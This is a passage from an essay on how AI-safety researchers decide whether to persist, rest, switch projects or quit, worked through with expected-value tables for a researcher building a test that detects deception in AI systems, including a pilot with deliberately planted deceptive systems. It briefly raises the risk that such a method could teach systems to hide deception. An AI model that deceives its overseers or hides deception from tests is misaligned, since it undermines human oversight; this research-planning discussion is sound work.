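A researcher who changes her plan pursues the same goal in another way, as MIRI did when it turned from research to campaigning. Her decision should depend on evidence about her method. If her test for deception keeps missing examples that a colleague has planted, or if no company would ever use it, she should consider another plan, whatever she thinks of humanity's chances.

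She might instead leave the work herself and hope that others continue it. Her health, family and abilities matter most in this decision, along with how well her replacement would do the job. If the replacement would do it 90 percent as well, the project loses only the other 10 percent when she leaves. She may also come back, as Thomas Clarkson returned to the campaign against the slave trade after about ten years away.

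A person who gives up the goal stops trying to prevent an AI catastrophe at all. A low estimate of humanity's chance of survival isn't enough to justify that. Better reasons would be strong evidence that the danger has passed, that nothing anyone does could make a difference, or that the person could do more good elsewhere.

A researcher who needs a holiday may mistake her tiredness for evidence that her method is bad. If the method really is bad, she may wrongly conclude that humanity is doomed.

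### Choosing between a 1 percent project, a second project and rest

Suppose the researcher wants to build a test that catches deception even in systems smarter than the people testing them. She gives the project a 1 percent chance of working within two years, and guesses that success would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. She could instead improve a test that companies already use. She gives that a 40 percent chance of working, but guesses that success would add only 0.02 percentage points.

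She is also exhausted, and both estimates assume that she first takes three months off. Without that break, she expects to work so slowly and carelessly that each project's chance of success would halve.

| Choice | Chance of working | Gain in survival if it works | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test, without rest | 0.5% | 1 point | 0.005 points |
| New test, after rest | 1% | 1 point | 0.010 points |
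| Improved test, without rest | 20% | 0.02 points | 0.004 points |
| Improved test, after rest | 40% | 0.02 points | 0.008 points |

She should rest first, whichever project she prefers. The new test looks slightly better, but her guesses are too rough for the difference between 0.010 and 0.008 to mean much. Finding out quickly whether the new test has any promise would be more useful than comparing these guesses.

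She therefore plans a short pilot. A colleague will hide deceptive behavior in ten small systems and leave ten others honest. To pass, she must find at least eight of the deceptive systems and wrongly flag no more than one honest one. She thinks a sound method would pass 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 10 percent. A pass would raise her estimate for the new test from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent, and she would continue. A failure would lower it to about 0.2 percent, and she would switch. She would then have less time for the second project, so its chance of working would fall to perhaps 35 percent, for an average gain of 0.007 points, which is still about three times what she could expect from persisting.

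She has an 89 percent chance of failing the pilot, but this plan still gains about 0.014 points on average, more than committing to either project from the start. If she has been too optimistic and the new test has only a 0.2 percent chance, the plan is worth about 0.008 points, the same as starting with the second project. Her optimism would have done almost no harm, because the pilot is small and she is willing to stop.

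She should write down the pass mark, the date and her next step, and give a copy to her colleague. Otherwise, if she finds seven deceptive systems, she may decide that is close enough. The next step matters because planning can also make people stubborn. In *Getting trapped in a dead end*, people who tended to make if-then plans found it easier to take up new goals, but in one of the two studies they found it harder to let go of old ones. "If I fail, I start on the second project on Monday" may therefore work better than "if I fail, I stop".

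Her note should cover other surprises too. If another team builds a better test, she should compare the projects again. If she finds that her method could teach systems to hide deception, she should stop immediately and get advice, without waiting for the pilot. If she sleeps badly for two weeks, she should take more time off before judging anything. She shouldn't reconsider the decision because of one bad night or one gloomy essay.

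### How each framing goes wrong

A framing that helps a researcher keep working can also stop her from noticing that she should change course. Nobody has tested the signs below, but she or a colleague could look for them every few months.

| Framing | How it goes wrong | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Token effort: she settles for having done something respectable | She can list what she did this month but can't explain how any of it might help people survive |
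| Playing to outs | Fantasy plans: she assumes whatever her plan needs | Her estimate of an assumption rose after she built a plan on it |
| Stoic aim | Complacency: she is content with her effort and stops checking it | She blames every failure on other people and hasn't changed her method after any of them |
| Revolt | Self-dramatising: she enjoys being the one who fights on | She turns down dull work that would help more, or feels let down by good news |
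| Hope | False belief: encouragement turns into a forecast | Her odds improve when she needs cheering up, and she wouldn't bet on them |

A sign of trouble is a good reason to compare the project with its alternatives again, but it doesn't prove that the project is bad. A researcher who enjoys seeing herself as a lonely rebel, for example, may still be working on the best idea available.

If her outs have become fantasies, she can also ask Yudkowsky's question about which parts of the work would still help if a different miracle happened. If she has become complacent, she can ask Turner's question about what it would take to succeed.
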